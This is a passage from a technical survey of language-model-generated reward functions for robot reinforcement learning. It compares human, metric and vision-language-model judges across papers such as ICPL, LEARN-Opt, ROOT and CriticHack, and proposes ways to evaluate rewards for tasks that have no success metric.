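For the main results in the REvolve paper, Hazra and colleagues wrote a metric for each task instead of using these ratings, because Elo ratings are relative and can't compare policies that were never matched against each other. The humanoid's metric, for example, is its average forward speed if it stays upright for all 1,000 steps, and zero otherwise. They plotted the scores over seven generations, and REvolve beat everything except the human driver, with two random seeds per method.

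So none of the three tasks strictly lacked a metric. GPT-4's prompt for the driving task even stated the performance criterion, including a speed of 9 to 10.5 metres per second, no crashes and a position near the centre of the road. The metric also includes most of these requirements.

The experiment is still informative because the human-guided searches scored higher on the written metric than the Auto versions, even though only the Auto versions selected by it. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people's feedback was more detailed than the automatic reports, at least for the humanoid and the hand. But the viewers both voted and commented, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

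One result also supports the complaint about written metrics. Hazra and colleagues used the best driving rewards to train new policies in a scene with heavier traffic. REvolve's car scored 0.68 on the metric, close to the human driver's 0.75, even though its episodes ended after 135 steps on average and the human drove for all 1,000.

### Simulated people

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, asked less of the viewer. (This is a different Yu from the lead author of L2R.) In their method, In-Context Preference Learning, a language model writes six working reward functions per round, and a person picks the best and the worst of the six resulting videos. The model receives both reward functions, the values that their terms took during training, and a history of earlier winners with notes on how each differed from the last. After five rounds, the person chooses among the five winners. Counted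 as pairwise comparisons, picking the best of six takes five and picking the worst of the rest takes four, so the total is

5 × (5 + 4) + 4 = 49.

In their large-scale experiments on nine Isaac Gym tasks, Yu and colleagues used each task's sparse reward, rather than a person, to pick the best and worst candidates. This reward is the same metric, F, that Eureka uses. GPT-4 was never given F's code or values, but every choice still depended on F.

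ICPL did about as well as a version of Eureka that was also limited to six candidates per round. The Ant scored 12.04 with ICPL and 10.86 with Eureka, and the Allegro robot hand scored 25.03 and 25.25. This partly fills a gap in Eureka's own experiments, which always put F in the prompt. GPT-4 evidently doesn't need to see the scores as long as the method for selecting candidates is reliable. The comparison can't show how well ICPL or Eureka would do with unreliable selection.

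Yu and colleagues also compared ICPL with older methods that train a neural network to predict preferences. Even with 15,000 simulated comparisons, these methods did worse than ICPL on all but the two easiest tasks. This is good evidence that GPT-4's prior knowledge greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. But the simulated judgments were based on exact values of F and a standard that never changed, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that real people are likely to be harder to learn from.

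They then recruited five volunteers for the same tasks. They left out three tasks that the model had solved without feedback, and also Anymal, in which a four-legged robot follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell from the video whether it was obeying. Five tasks remained. A higher score is better, including for the quadcopter:

| Task | No feedback | Simulated preferences | Real people |
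|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 | −0.020 | −0.018 |
| Ant | 9.35 | 12.04 | 11.14 |
| Humanoid | 8.31 | 9.23 | 8.39 |
| Shadow Hand | 9.48 | 13.23 | 10.74 |
| Allegro Hand | 23.88 | 25.03 | 24.13 |

On the Ant task, preferences from real people produced about two thirds of the gain that simulated preferences did. The share was about a third on Shadow Hand and less than a tenth on the Humanoid. On the quadcopter, the differences are much smaller than the standard deviations. Yu and colleagues count three of the five tasks as improvements over no feedback.

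Two things complicate the comparison between the simulated and human trials. The simulated trials used GPT-4 and the human trials used GPT-4o, so both the model and the judge changed. The paper also defines the score as the highest F that any candidate reached across the repeated searches, so the table doesn't show whether a volunteer preferred a different candidate.

### A jump without a metric

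Two further volunteers worked on making a humanoid "jump like a real human", a task that had no metric. Most often, the robot lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, a trick that would have passed a metric for height off the ground. One volunteer rejected it in the first round and preferred a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the floor. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping.

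For comparison, Yu and colleagues generated 180 reward functions without feedback and had a volunteer pick the best video. Twenty new volunteers then saw this video and ICPL's in random order, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If viewers had no preference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 0.3% of the time. This is the clearest case in these papers of people recognising something a simple metric would have missed. However, everyone judged the same two videos, as in the Eureka team's vote among 20 students.

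### Satisfied compared with what?

The volunteers for the jump had a fixed goal, but *ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, presents a system for users who may change the goal after every video. An annotator watches a robot arm and writes a request in everyday language, such as to restack some cubes in a different order. GPT-4o works out what the request refers to and divides the job into stages, and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, writes the reward code. The annotator picks the best of several resulting videos, and the next request starts from there. *ROSETTA* reports an average success rate of 87% and human satisfaction of 86% over 116 requests.

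The 87% figure relies on the generated code's own definition of success. If the model misunderstands the request, a policy can meet that definition while doing the wrong task. Srivastava and colleagues report that when a request was oddly phrased, the system sometimes returned the previous reward almost unchanged, and the robot then did the old task very well. The figure also uses the policy with the highest success rate, which annotators chose only 66% of the time.

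The 86% is the share of requests after which the annotator was more satisfied than with the previous video, so a poor video can count towards it if the one before was worse. The average satisfaction score was 79, on a scale from 0 to 100 where 50 is neutral. Annotators may also be satisfied when the robot hasn't completed the task. One gave 75 to a video of a robot trying to spin a ball while pushing it, and wrote, "Although it was not complete, I enjoyed it."

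The person who made a request is arguably the best judge of whether the robot fulfilled it, but that person had also chosen the video, and nobody else judged the result. The instructions also narrowed the range of requests by telling annotators not to comment on speed, although some did.

The survey is better than a single vote because it asks separately whether the robot did what the person requested, whether anything got worse, and whether the robot changed something nobody had mentioned. Robotics experts also read the code and rated how well it matched each request. Their combined score was 78%, excluding requests they found hard to interpret.

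### When the user and the expert disagree

Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, tried to reconcile the user's instruction with the expert's metric before the search begins. A language model does this "user-expert reconciling" without users and experts meeting. It reads the user's description, the expert's success code and the environment, then rewrites the description to fit a template. The template covers the robots and objects, their starting conditions, their goal states and what may happen after the goal. A second model then writes rewards from the new description without seeing the success code.

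This could help with the contradictory door tasks in Bi-DexHands. But the procedure corrects the wording to match the metric, so if the metric leaves something out, as Kettle's does, the procedure gives the model no independent sign of the omission. It also passes information from the success code to the model that writes the rewards, in words instead of code, and the user doesn't get to approve the new wording.

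Heng and colleagues tested the system on the 20 Bi-DexHands tasks. It beat Eureka on nine, matched it on five and did slightly worse on six. In an ablation on four tasks, they describe the gain from reconciliation alone as marginal. A table tracking which variables had appeared in successful rewards improved results more consistently. If a task has no success code, the first model can write some, using another task's code as an example, but they report no result for this step.

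### What the judging costs

In REvolve, watching both clips of 1,400 pairs one after the other would take about 27 hours, or roughly 15 minutes of human time for each of the 112 candidates. Training took much longer. For driving, each generation ran on 16 GPUs for about 50 hours, or 50 GPU-hours per candidate, and seven generations took around two weeks. ICPL needed far less compute, with a full experiment taking under a day on one GPU, but its volunteers still waited several hours between rounds. People's standards can drift during such gaps. REvolve used comparisons instead of absolute ratings partly because people would have had to adjust their scale as the policies improved.

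Agreement between raters is harder to assess, because a joint verdict or an Elo rating conceals it. If one policy wins 60% of its comparisons, every viewer may see a slight advantage, or three in five may like a style that the others dislike. Simple percentages can mislead as well. Suppose two raters each pass 96% of the clips, close to the rates for Text2Reward's locomotion tasks. Even if they judged at random, they would agree on

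0.96² + 0.04² = 92.3% of the clips.

If the raters agreed 95% of the time, when chance alone would give 92.3%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, would be only (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few failures in the sample, it is hard to tell whether the raters can recognise one.

Viewers can't see some of what matters. Drawing the command on the screen might have let them judge Anymal's behaviour. Force is more difficult to judge, since a viewer can see where a gripper pulls on a cabinet but not how hard.

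Other researchers can't rerun a panel of people as they would a formula, but they can show the same clips to a new panel. For Elo ratings, the trained policies have to be public too, because a rating of 1575 is no use to someone with a new driving policy unless they can compare that policy directly with the old ones. Storage is a small obstacle, since Hazra and colleagues needed about 2.5 GB per generation.

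### A protocol for the Ant

For Text2Reward's "lie down" task, a sound test would start with a rule fixed in writing before anyone watches a clip. The rule might require the Ant's torso to rest on the ground, right way up, for three seconds. The researchers would train six policies on GPT-4's reward and six on a reward written by a person for the comparison, then pair them at random. If the two rewards were equally good, the same reward would do better in all six pairs only about 3% of the time.

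Three raters from outside the team who had not guided the search would watch the clips in random order, without knowing which reward produced each one. Some clips would show deliberate failures. Each rater would decide independently whether the Ant had met the rule, with "can't tell" as an option, and then say separately how much they liked the movement.

The paper would report the results for every policy, the raters' instructions and pay, their agreement before any discussion, the share of "can't tell" answers and the hours spent. It would also make the clips, policies and individual verdicts public. With ten 20-second clips per policy, the rating would take the three raters two hours in total, plus a few minutes for the deliberate failures.

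## Can a model supply the missing metric or judgement?

A language model could replace the human part of the evaluation by writing the success metric from a description of the task, or by judging the rollouts as a human viewer would. Researchers have built both kinds of system, and some find good reward functions without using a human-written metric in the search. But to show that the results are good, researchers have mostly still relied on a human metric or human viewers.

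### A metric written from a description

LEARN-Opt, by Cardenoso and Caarls, needs two texts from the user. One explains what the robot is, what each observation and action means, and when an episode ends. The other is a one-line objective, such as making the Ant run forward as fast as possible. LEARN-Opt doesn't read the environment's code. A language model writes eight reward functions, and LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each and saves the observations and actions in a table with named columns.

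It then builds its own metric from the table:

1. A planner, which is a language model with a prompt to think step by step, works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a measurement in words.
2. A coder turns the proposal into a Python function and runs it on the saved data.
3. The coder writes a second function that ranks the candidates by this measurement. This function settles, for example, whether a high or a low value is better.

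Cardenoso and Caarls call the pair of functions an analyser. LEARN-Opt builds three analysers in the first round and reuses them in every later round. Each analyser picks one of the eight candidates as the best, and the majority choice wins. The language model then receives the winner's code and measurements and writes eight variations. This revision happens five times.

Cardenoso and Caarls tested LEARN-Opt with GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, on five tasks in Isaac Lab, the successor to Isaac Gym. They compared it with the benchmark's expert rewards and with a version of Eureka with a human-written F. Each system ran ten times per task. The table gives results for new policies trained on the final rewards, using four random seeds that the search had not used. All figures come from human metrics.

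| Task and metric | Expert reward | Eureka, average run | LEARN-Opt, average run | Eureka, best run | LEARN-Opt, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, error in pole angle × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 5.59 | 4.52 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter, distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.55 | 5.30 | 7.82 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 3.99 | 4.46 | 5.90 | 5.42 |
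| Cabinet, share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.52 |

On all five tasks, the average run of either system did worse than the expert reward. For each system, the best of ten runs beat the expert reward on four tasks. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the results of automated reward design vary widely from run to run, and that users should run the search several times and keep the best result.

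That advice is hard to follow without a metric, because the "best run" columns use the human metric to identify the best run. LEARN-Opt's analysers might be able to choose among ten finished rewards, but Cardenoso and Caarls report no test of this. Until someone tests it, the average columns are the better guide to what a user without a metric would get.

### What the human metric adds

To measure how good the model-written metrics are, Cardenoso and Caarls ran a version of LEARN-Opt that used the human metric to choose the winners and was otherwise unchanged. On the Ant task, the mean peak speed (the speed with the random seed from the search) was 6.27 ± 2.40 with model-written metrics and 8.12 ± 0.42 with the human one. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs, so the gap is about 2.4 standard errors and probably real. The difference in spread may matter more to a user, because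 some runs with model-written metrics did very badly, while a typical run with the human metric did well.

The same pattern holds for the Quadcopter, whose mean distance from the goal fell from 0.64 ± 0.54 to 0.35 ± 0.07 when the human metric was restored. The Humanoid improved a little, from 4.93 to 5.33.

It is odd that the Ant loses so much, since its metric is very obvious. The description given to LEARN-Opt even lists forward speed among the observations. Perhaps some analysers measured something related, such as how long the Ant stayed upright, and preferred slower candidates.

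On the cabinet task, the human metric made almost no difference (0.36 without it and 0.38 with it). This is weak evidence for model-written metrics, because the cabinet description already defines the drawer as open when its joint passes 0.35. The human metric uses the same threshold, so an analyser only had to copy the definition. The Cartpole description likewise defines upright as a pole angle of zero, and the human metric measures the squared distance from zero.

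Cardenoso and Caarls wrote these descriptions themselves, partly from the environments' source code. They attribute Eureka's near-total failure on the cabinet to a gap between the objective and the code that Eureka received. If so, much of LEARN-Opt's largest win over Eureka came from a better description, which a person had to write.

Human metrics also helped to choose LEARN-Opt's settings. Cardenoso and Caarls took 150 sets of candidates and checked how often the analysers picked the same winner as the human metric. Agreement improved as they went from one analyser to three, then levelled off. It fell when each analyser used more measurements. They settled on three analysers with one measurement each. The check covered the Ant, the Humanoid and the cabinet, three of the five tasks in the final test. The two settings are small whole numbers that can't carry much information about a task,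 so this leak from the human metrics is minor. But it means nobody has shown how to choose the settings for a kind of task that has no human metric.

### What voting can and can't fix

The three analysers are there because any one of them might settle on a bad measurement. Suppose there are only two candidates, one better than the other, and each analyser picks the better one 70% of the time. If the analysers err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

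0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%.

If all three analysers always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right 70% of the time, the same as each analyser alone. If they share one verdict half of the time and judge independently the other half, the vote is right 74.2% of the time. Voting can also lower accuracy. On a task where each analyser is right 40% of the time, the majority of three independent analysers is right 35.2% of the time.

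LEARN-Opt's analysers seem likely to share mistakes, because they all come from the same language model, which is given the same description at a low temperature (a setting that makes its output vary little between calls). The test on 150 sets also suggests this. Five independent analysers would be right 83.7% of the time in the example, but Cardenoso and Caarls found no significant gain from using more than three. The example's reasoning still applies to their analysers, although its percentages don't, because they choose among eight candidates instead of two.

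### A model that grades its own levels

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares a human metric with a model's own scores inside the same search. The agent designs game levels by changing the tiles of a 16-by-16 dungeon, and GPT-4o writes the agent's reward function from a short story. In one story, the player has to meet a bat, pick up a key and leave through a door.

The human metric for this story finds the player's route with a path-finding algorithm and checks which monsters stand within two tiles of it. In the alternative, the language model gives ten finished levels a score from 0 to 1. The search uses this score to choose which earlier reward function to develop further. Baek and colleagues organised the search in two ways, as a tree and as a graph in which the model also receives other high-scoring rewards.

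| Search | Score that guides it | Without feedback | With feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Human metric | 0.001 | 0.163 | +0.162 |
| Tree | Model's own score | 0.261 | 0.050 | −0.211 |
| Graph | Human metric | 0.053 | 0.142 | +0.090 |
| Graph | Model's own score | 0.125 | 0.069 | −0.056 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that inaccurate scores from the model often misdirected the search. The changes after feedback overstate this effect because the starting points are so different. The "without feedback" rewards came from a single attempt, before any score could influence the search, so the gap between 0.001 and 0.261 is presumably luck. The results with feedback are a fairer comparison, and the human metric still does better in them, by 0.163 to 0.050 and by 0.142 to 0.069. Even this lead is weak evidence, because averages for similar searches in the paper's main experiment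 had standard deviations of about 0.2.

The levels also show why self-grading can be difficult. The model has to trace a route through 256 tiles to know whether a player will meet the bat. A short path-finding program does this without error. A model that wrote such a program, as LEARN-Opt's coder does, might do better than one that estimates a score directly, but Baek and colleagues did not test this.

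### Choosing racing drivers by video

A vision-language model can look at the behaviour itself, which might help with a request such as clean racing. In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues asked for an agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten reward functions. A filter keeps the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far, and the system trains a driver on each. GPT-4.1 then compares the five drivers in all ten pairs. For each pair, it receives up to three minutes of video in 15-second clips, along with the game's data for every frame, and describes how the two drivers differ in each clip. A language model reads all the descriptions and names the better driver; it cannot call a tie. The system picks a winner by ranking the drivers statistically from the ten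 verdicts, and one of the researchers writes comments on that driver for the next round.

To find out how much the person's comments mattered, Ma and colleagues also ran a version in which a language model wrote the comments instead. A third version kept the human comments but had GPT-4o write only one reward per round, so the VLM had nothing to choose between. Text2Reward's interactive mode works in roughly this way.

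They then graded the final drivers with their own metric. Each driver starts last in a four-lap race against 19 of the game's built-in opponents, and its score is its finishing place. A driver that spends too long touching other cars or off the track counts as last. To set these limits, Ma and colleagues trained five copies of GT Sophy and used the worst collision time and the worst off-track time among them. GT Sophy is a superhuman agent whose reward function human experts had refined over time.

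| Version of the search | Within the limits | Better average place than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| VLM selection, human comments | 10 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| VLM selection, model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Three of the ten searches produced a driver with a better average place than GT Sophy's, which is impressive without F. But if human comments made no difference, the number of valid drivers would fall from ten to three by chance only about 0.3% of the time. Most of the drivers produced without comments broke the limits on collisions and leaving the track, so the person seems to have supplied much of the sportsmanship. The benefit of VLM selection is less certain, because chance could easily produce differences of ten against eight and three against one, and the version with VLM selection also had more rewards to choose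 from.

In a separate, direct test of the VLM's verdicts, ten people who knew the game judged pairs of drivers from ten randomly chosen rounds, and at least two people judged each pair.

| Who or what judged | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| VLM with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| VLM with video only | 63.0% |

A coin would agree half the time, so 63% is not much for a judge that has to rely on its eyes. A rough model makes the figures easier to read. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and everyone errs independently. Two people who are each right with probability p then agree with probability

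p² + (1 − p)²,

and 78.5% agreement implies that p is about 0.88. By the same reasoning, the VLM is right about 82% of the time with both kinds of input and 67% of the time with video alone. Most of its skill on this task came from the logged data, whereas the people had only the videos.

Ma and colleagues also acknowledged that the filter that discards half of the rewards before training could predict which of two rewards would produce the better driver only after about 100 stored preferences. A search collected at most 40, so the filter probably contributed little.

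Finally, Ma and colleagues asked for two behaviours that nobody had tried to train in the game: racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible. According to human evaluations, one search was enough for each, but they report no scores and make no claim about how good the drivers are. Of the system's tasks, these two come closest to having no metric, and they have the weakest evidence.

### Comments in place of votes

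A VLM can also explain what went wrong while another part of the system chooses the reward. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RE-GoT, a system in which GPT-4o first draws up a graph of the task. The nodes are stages, such as "the button is not pressed yet", and the edges are the movements between them. A motion planner handles the simple movements. For the others, GPT-4o writes a reward function and a success condition, and the system trains a policy. Gemini 1.5 Pro then watches video of the policy and lists problems with the motion and possible changes to the reward, and GPT-4o rewrites the code.

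On ten household tasks from RoboGen, a system that generates tasks and rewards with a language model, RE-GoT raised the average success rate from 42.25% to 74.5%. On four ManiSkill2 tasks, it averaged about 93.7% success, doing roughly as well as the expert reward on three and much better on the fourth, Pick Cube.

ManiSkill2 comes with human success metrics, but for the RoboGen tasks, Yao and colleagues don't say what decided whether an attempt succeeded. GPT-4o wrote success conditions for the steps that needed training. If those conditions were also used to grade the final policies, the 74.5% measures how often the policies met GPT-4o's own standard.

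It is also unclear how much the VLM contributed. When Yao and colleagues removed the graph, success rates hardly improved, but they report no results without the video feedback. Success at turning on a lamp rose from 57.5% after two rounds to 80% after eight, which could be due to the VLM's comments or to more attempts. Performance at opening a cabinet drawer fell late in training, and Yao and colleagues suspect the VLM misread the videos.

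### Gaits that a model judged well and a formula judged badly

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) studies requests about how to move, which are the hardest to write metrics for. Its seven tasks include making the Ant crawl sideways like a crab and making the Unitree Go2, a robot dog, trot, pace and canter.

ROOT stores every experiment in a tree, with the reward code, the trained policy, measurements such as survival and speed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's description of the videos. Before each new attempt, one language-model agent proposes which earlier reward to return to and what to change, another criticises the proposal, and a third writes the final plan. At the end, the system compares the descriptions of all the policies and returns the policy that seems to match the request best. The agents are prompted to go by the measurements when a video description conflicts with recorded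 survival or motion.

Sadikoglu and colleagues checked the results in three ways. They wrote a metric for each gait based on the timing of the robot's footsteps, had a panel of three other VLMs rate the videos from 1 to 5, and showed people pairs of videos without naming the method. The panel gave ROOT an average of 4.14, against 3.56 for the best competing system. Excluding ties, people preferred ROOT's policies in between 51% of comparisons, which is nearly an even split, and 63%, depending on the task.

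The panel and the footstep metrics often disagreed:

| Task | System | Gait accuracy by footstep metric | Average rating by the VLM panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | ROOT | 86.8% | 4.67 |
| Trot | L2R | 9.8% | 4.61 |
| Trot | LAPP | 0.0% | 3.94 |
| Crab crawl | ROOT | 47.7% | 4.44 |
| Crab crawl | Text2Reward | 65.2% | 2.72 |

The panel gave L2R, the older system with ready-made reward terms, nearly the same rating for its trot as ROOT, although L2R's gait accuracy was about a ninth as high. L2R's score of 3.56 also made it the strongest competitor in the panel's ranking. LAPP, which learns a reward from a language model's preferences, got almost 4 out of 5 with an accuracy of zero. The panel gave these ratings even though it had facts from the simulator about falls as well as pictures.

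The metric deserves some suspicion too. For trotting, it multiplies four scores, for survival, speed, footstep pattern and smoothness:

accuracy = 100 × S × V × C × M.

A robot that trots in perfect rhythm at the wrong speed can therefore score close to zero, and a viewer who rated only its coordination would be right to give it a 5. On the crab crawl, human viewers preferred ROOT to the other systems as a group even though Text2Reward had the higher footstep score. Considering the three checks together, Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that VLM ratings alone can't establish correct coordination. That seems right, and it means that someone with only a VLM can't verify coordination.

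An experiment on three of the tasks gives better evidence that video comments help the search. Without the record of earlier experiments, average gait accuracy fell from 51.2% to 10.7%. With the videos removed as well, it fell to 1.9%. These figures come from the footstep metrics, so they don't depend on a VLM's assessment of its own output. But the paper's standard deviations cover only repeated runs of the selected policy, not repeated searches, which can vary a lot, as LEARN-Opt's ten runs showed. Sadikoglu and colleagues also never removed only the videos, so their value in the full system is unknown.

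### Training against the judge

In all of these systems, policies train on reward code, and the VLM only influences which code they get. *CriticHack* tests the harder case in which a policy trains directly on a visual reward model's score. The robot has to open the middle drawer, and opening the upper drawer instead counts as a wrong-object failure. Robometer, the main reward model in the study, estimates the probability of success from eight frames. The researchers determined every outcome from the positions and contacts in the simulator, which the reward models don't have access to.

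| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| Trained on RoboReward-8B, another visual model | 23.1% | 25.7% |
| Trained on the simulator's own completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% |

In the last row, training on the simulator's completion signal raised success and left the wrong-drawer rate nearly unchanged, so the robot can improve at the task without opening more wrong drawers. On a physical arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for the policies trained on the completion signal.

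Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. A common measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the first policy's rollouts it was 0.850. But between successes and wrong-drawer failures it was only 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure, and wrong-drawer attempts were only 17% of all failures at that point:

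0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

The 0.914 is for the other failures, in which the robot mostly achieved little, and almost any judge could recognise those. After training, wrong-drawer attempts made up about 34% of the failures. If Robometer were exactly as good as before on each kind, its overall AUROC would now be

0.34 × 0.539 + 0.66 × 0.914 ≈ 0.79.

The judge hasn't changed in this calculation. Training has simply produced more of the rollouts on which it is close to guessing.

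### Why the wrong drawer becomes more common

*CriticHack* explains the effect with a standard result about training that also penalises a policy for moving far from where it started. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the original probability of each rollout by

exp(r / β),

where r is the rollout's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all rollouts. It doesn't have to score higher than a success.

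Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all rollouts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the other failures. If every rollout got the average score for its type and β were 0.5, the share of successes would rise from 17% to 30% and that of wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while the other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. These changes are close to those in the real experiment, although 0.5 is just a convenient value for β.

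The researchers used the same principle to predict results on a second task, in which the robot stacks a red cube and a decoy stands nearby. The policy mostly chooses a cube by its position, so a stack with the decoy competes directly with a stack with the right cube. Robometer scored decoy stacks higher than correct ones in one of three arrangements, and the researchers predicted trouble only in that one. Training raised decoy stacks there from 20% to 69% and eliminated them in the other two.

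Someone could use this to test a reward function before training. They would record a few hundred rollouts of the starting policy, label the outcomes, score the rollouts with it, and check whether any unwanted outcome scores higher than the rollouts it competes with. The test was right in all nine of the paper's studies, seven of them predicted in advance. The labels have to come from simulator code or from a person watching the videos, so the test still needs a human definition of the unwanted outcome, though that definition only has to be applied to one batch of rollouts.

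The paper also describes a fix for simulated tasks. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting place and renders the video again, so Robometer no longer gives credit for moving the wrong drawer. Training on this score raised success by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The fix can't help with faults that involve no other object, such as a clumsy gait.

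### Accuracy among the winners

Choosing among a few rewards puts much less optimization pressure on a judge's score than training a policy on that score does. In the Gran Turismo system, the VLM picks one of five drivers, four times. Even so, the user receives only the candidate the judge picks, so the judge's accuracy on that candidate matters more than its accuracy on a typical one.

In an invented example, a search produces 100 policies, and 10 of them do what the user asked. A VLM approves 9 of these 10, but also 18 of the 90 that failed. It therefore judges 81 of the 100 policies correctly (9 successes and 72 failures), close to the 82% estimated above for the racing judge. But only 9 of the 27 policies it approves do the task, or one in three. With the same judge, that share would be 100% if every candidate did the task and 0% if none did.

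The 18 failures that pass will also tend to be the ones that look like success, such as a robot opening a neighbouring drawer. A second VLM with the same weakness would approve many of them too. When GPT-4.1 judged RDA's policies, it similarly gave full marks to charger insertions that had almost certainly failed.

The papers on reward code barely address this question. Ma and colleagues come closest. They compared the VLM's choice of driver with a human ranking of the same five drivers, and the chosen driver tended to be near the top. This is encouraging for racing when the prompt includes game data, but it doesn't settle whether the VLM would judge as well on a task that has no metric. On the drawer task, the success test in Robometer's published training recipe approved 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes.

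A judge of that kind shouldn't make the final decision, but it can still save time. In the invented example, a person who used the VLM only to discard bad policies would watch 27 videos instead of 100 and miss one of the ten good policies.

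## How can a reward for a genuinely new task be tested?

When a task has no success metric, people or vision-language models can judge the rollouts, but researchers have mostly checked those judgements on tasks that do have a metric. How well those checks apply to a new task depends on what is new about it.

### Four degrees of novelty

- A new goal under an old metric. The code that detects success already exists, and only the target changes.
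- A new behaviour in a known environment. The simulator and its training settings have worked for other tasks, but someone has to decide what counts as success. Text2Reward's leg-waving Ant is an example.
- A new environment. Nobody knows yet which training settings work, or whether the simulator exposes the variables that a reward would need.
- A task whose success people have not agreed on. A written rule may not settle the matter, because the people affected want different things.

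The list is not strictly ordered. For example, LARGE's satellite network was a new environment for reward design, but it had standard performance measures.

People can disagree about how to measure even something that sounds simple, such as a car's progress. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to define progress as the share of the route that a car covers. By that measure, a car that always stops halfway is as good as one that completes half of its trips and never starts the rest. The researchers would prefer the second car. They add that the value of a drop-off point depends on the passenger's plans, which the car is unlikely to know.

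Ma and colleagues call Eureka's pen spinning "truly novel". The goal is new, but pen spinning keeps the Shadow Hand task's test of success, which is whether an object is within a threshold of its target orientation. One pass through the fixed sequence of targets counts as a cycle. The threshold is 0.1 for the cube, but the paper doesn't give one for the pen.

Eureka searched for a reward only on the random orientations used for pre-training, and Ma and colleagues reused that reward for the spinning. The search could therefore rely on an existing way to detect success. Although the movement was new and difficult, the result is little evidence of how Eureka would do on a task where no code can detect success.

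### Hiding a metric that exists

Researchers can test how a system performs without a metric by taking tasks that have one and hiding it. After the system produces its final rewards and policies, someone outside the team runs the metric on them once.

The metric has to stay hidden from the researchers as well as the language model. Otherwise it can influence the result through the researchers' choice of training settings, prompt, policy snapshot or restart, or through an instruction that quotes the success threshold. LEARN-Opt comes fairly close to meeting this standard, but its developers used human metrics to choose two of its settings.

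Running the metric only once also matters, because picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, as it does in Eureka's search.

Even a clean test covers a limited set of tasks. If a system succeeds on 16 of 20 tasks with hidden metrics, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar tasks is about 58% to 92%. To extend this result to tasks without a metric, researchers must assume that the system does equally well on both kinds of task after adjusting for every difference they recorded.

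An invented example shows what such an allowance can do. Suppose 80% of the tasks with metrics are simple and 20% are complicated, and the system's success rates on them are 0.9 and 0.5. Its overall score is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82.

If the proportions are reversed among the tasks without metrics, the estimate for them is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

This corrects for the mix of tasks, but it doesn't help if a complicated task without a metric is harder than a complicated task with one, and there are reasons to expect that. Tasks without a metric are often hard to specify. The makers of a benchmark expose the variables that their own metric needs, which are often useful in a reward too. Hiding the metric also leaves the benchmark's public code in the model's training data.

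A better sample would start from requests instead of metrics. Researchers could collect a few hundred things that users want a robot to do, draw 30 at random, and run the system on all 30. Outsiders would write a metric for each task, or agree on a verdict, only after these runs. This would take more work than reusing a benchmark. The outsiders would probably fail to agree on some requests, and it would be useful to know how often that happens.

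### Does the reward rank rollouts as people do?

Reward code can also be tested before anyone trains a policy on it. People rank a few recorded rollouts, and researchers compare that ranking with how the code's rewards order the same rollouts. CARD's preference test is similar, except that its labels come from the success metric instead of from people.

Here is an invented example for "the Ant waves a leg":

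| What the Ant does | People's rank | Total reward from the code |
|---|---|---|
| A: waves one leg while standing on the other three | 1 | 80 |
| B: waves the leg but shuffles sideways | 2 | 62 |
| C: lifts the leg once and holds it still | 3 | 30 |
| D: stands still | 4 | 12 |
| E: lies on its back with all four legs flailing | 5 | 21 |

Five rollouts make ten pairs. The code agrees with the people on nine of them and disagrees on D and E. Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

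(9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

A random order would do at least this well about 4% of the time, so five rollouts are enough to expose a reward that has little to do with the request. But the score doesn't show what is wrong with the reward. This code rewards leg movement and ignores which way up the Ant is, so an untrained Ant that keeps falling over may learn to flail long before it learns to wave.

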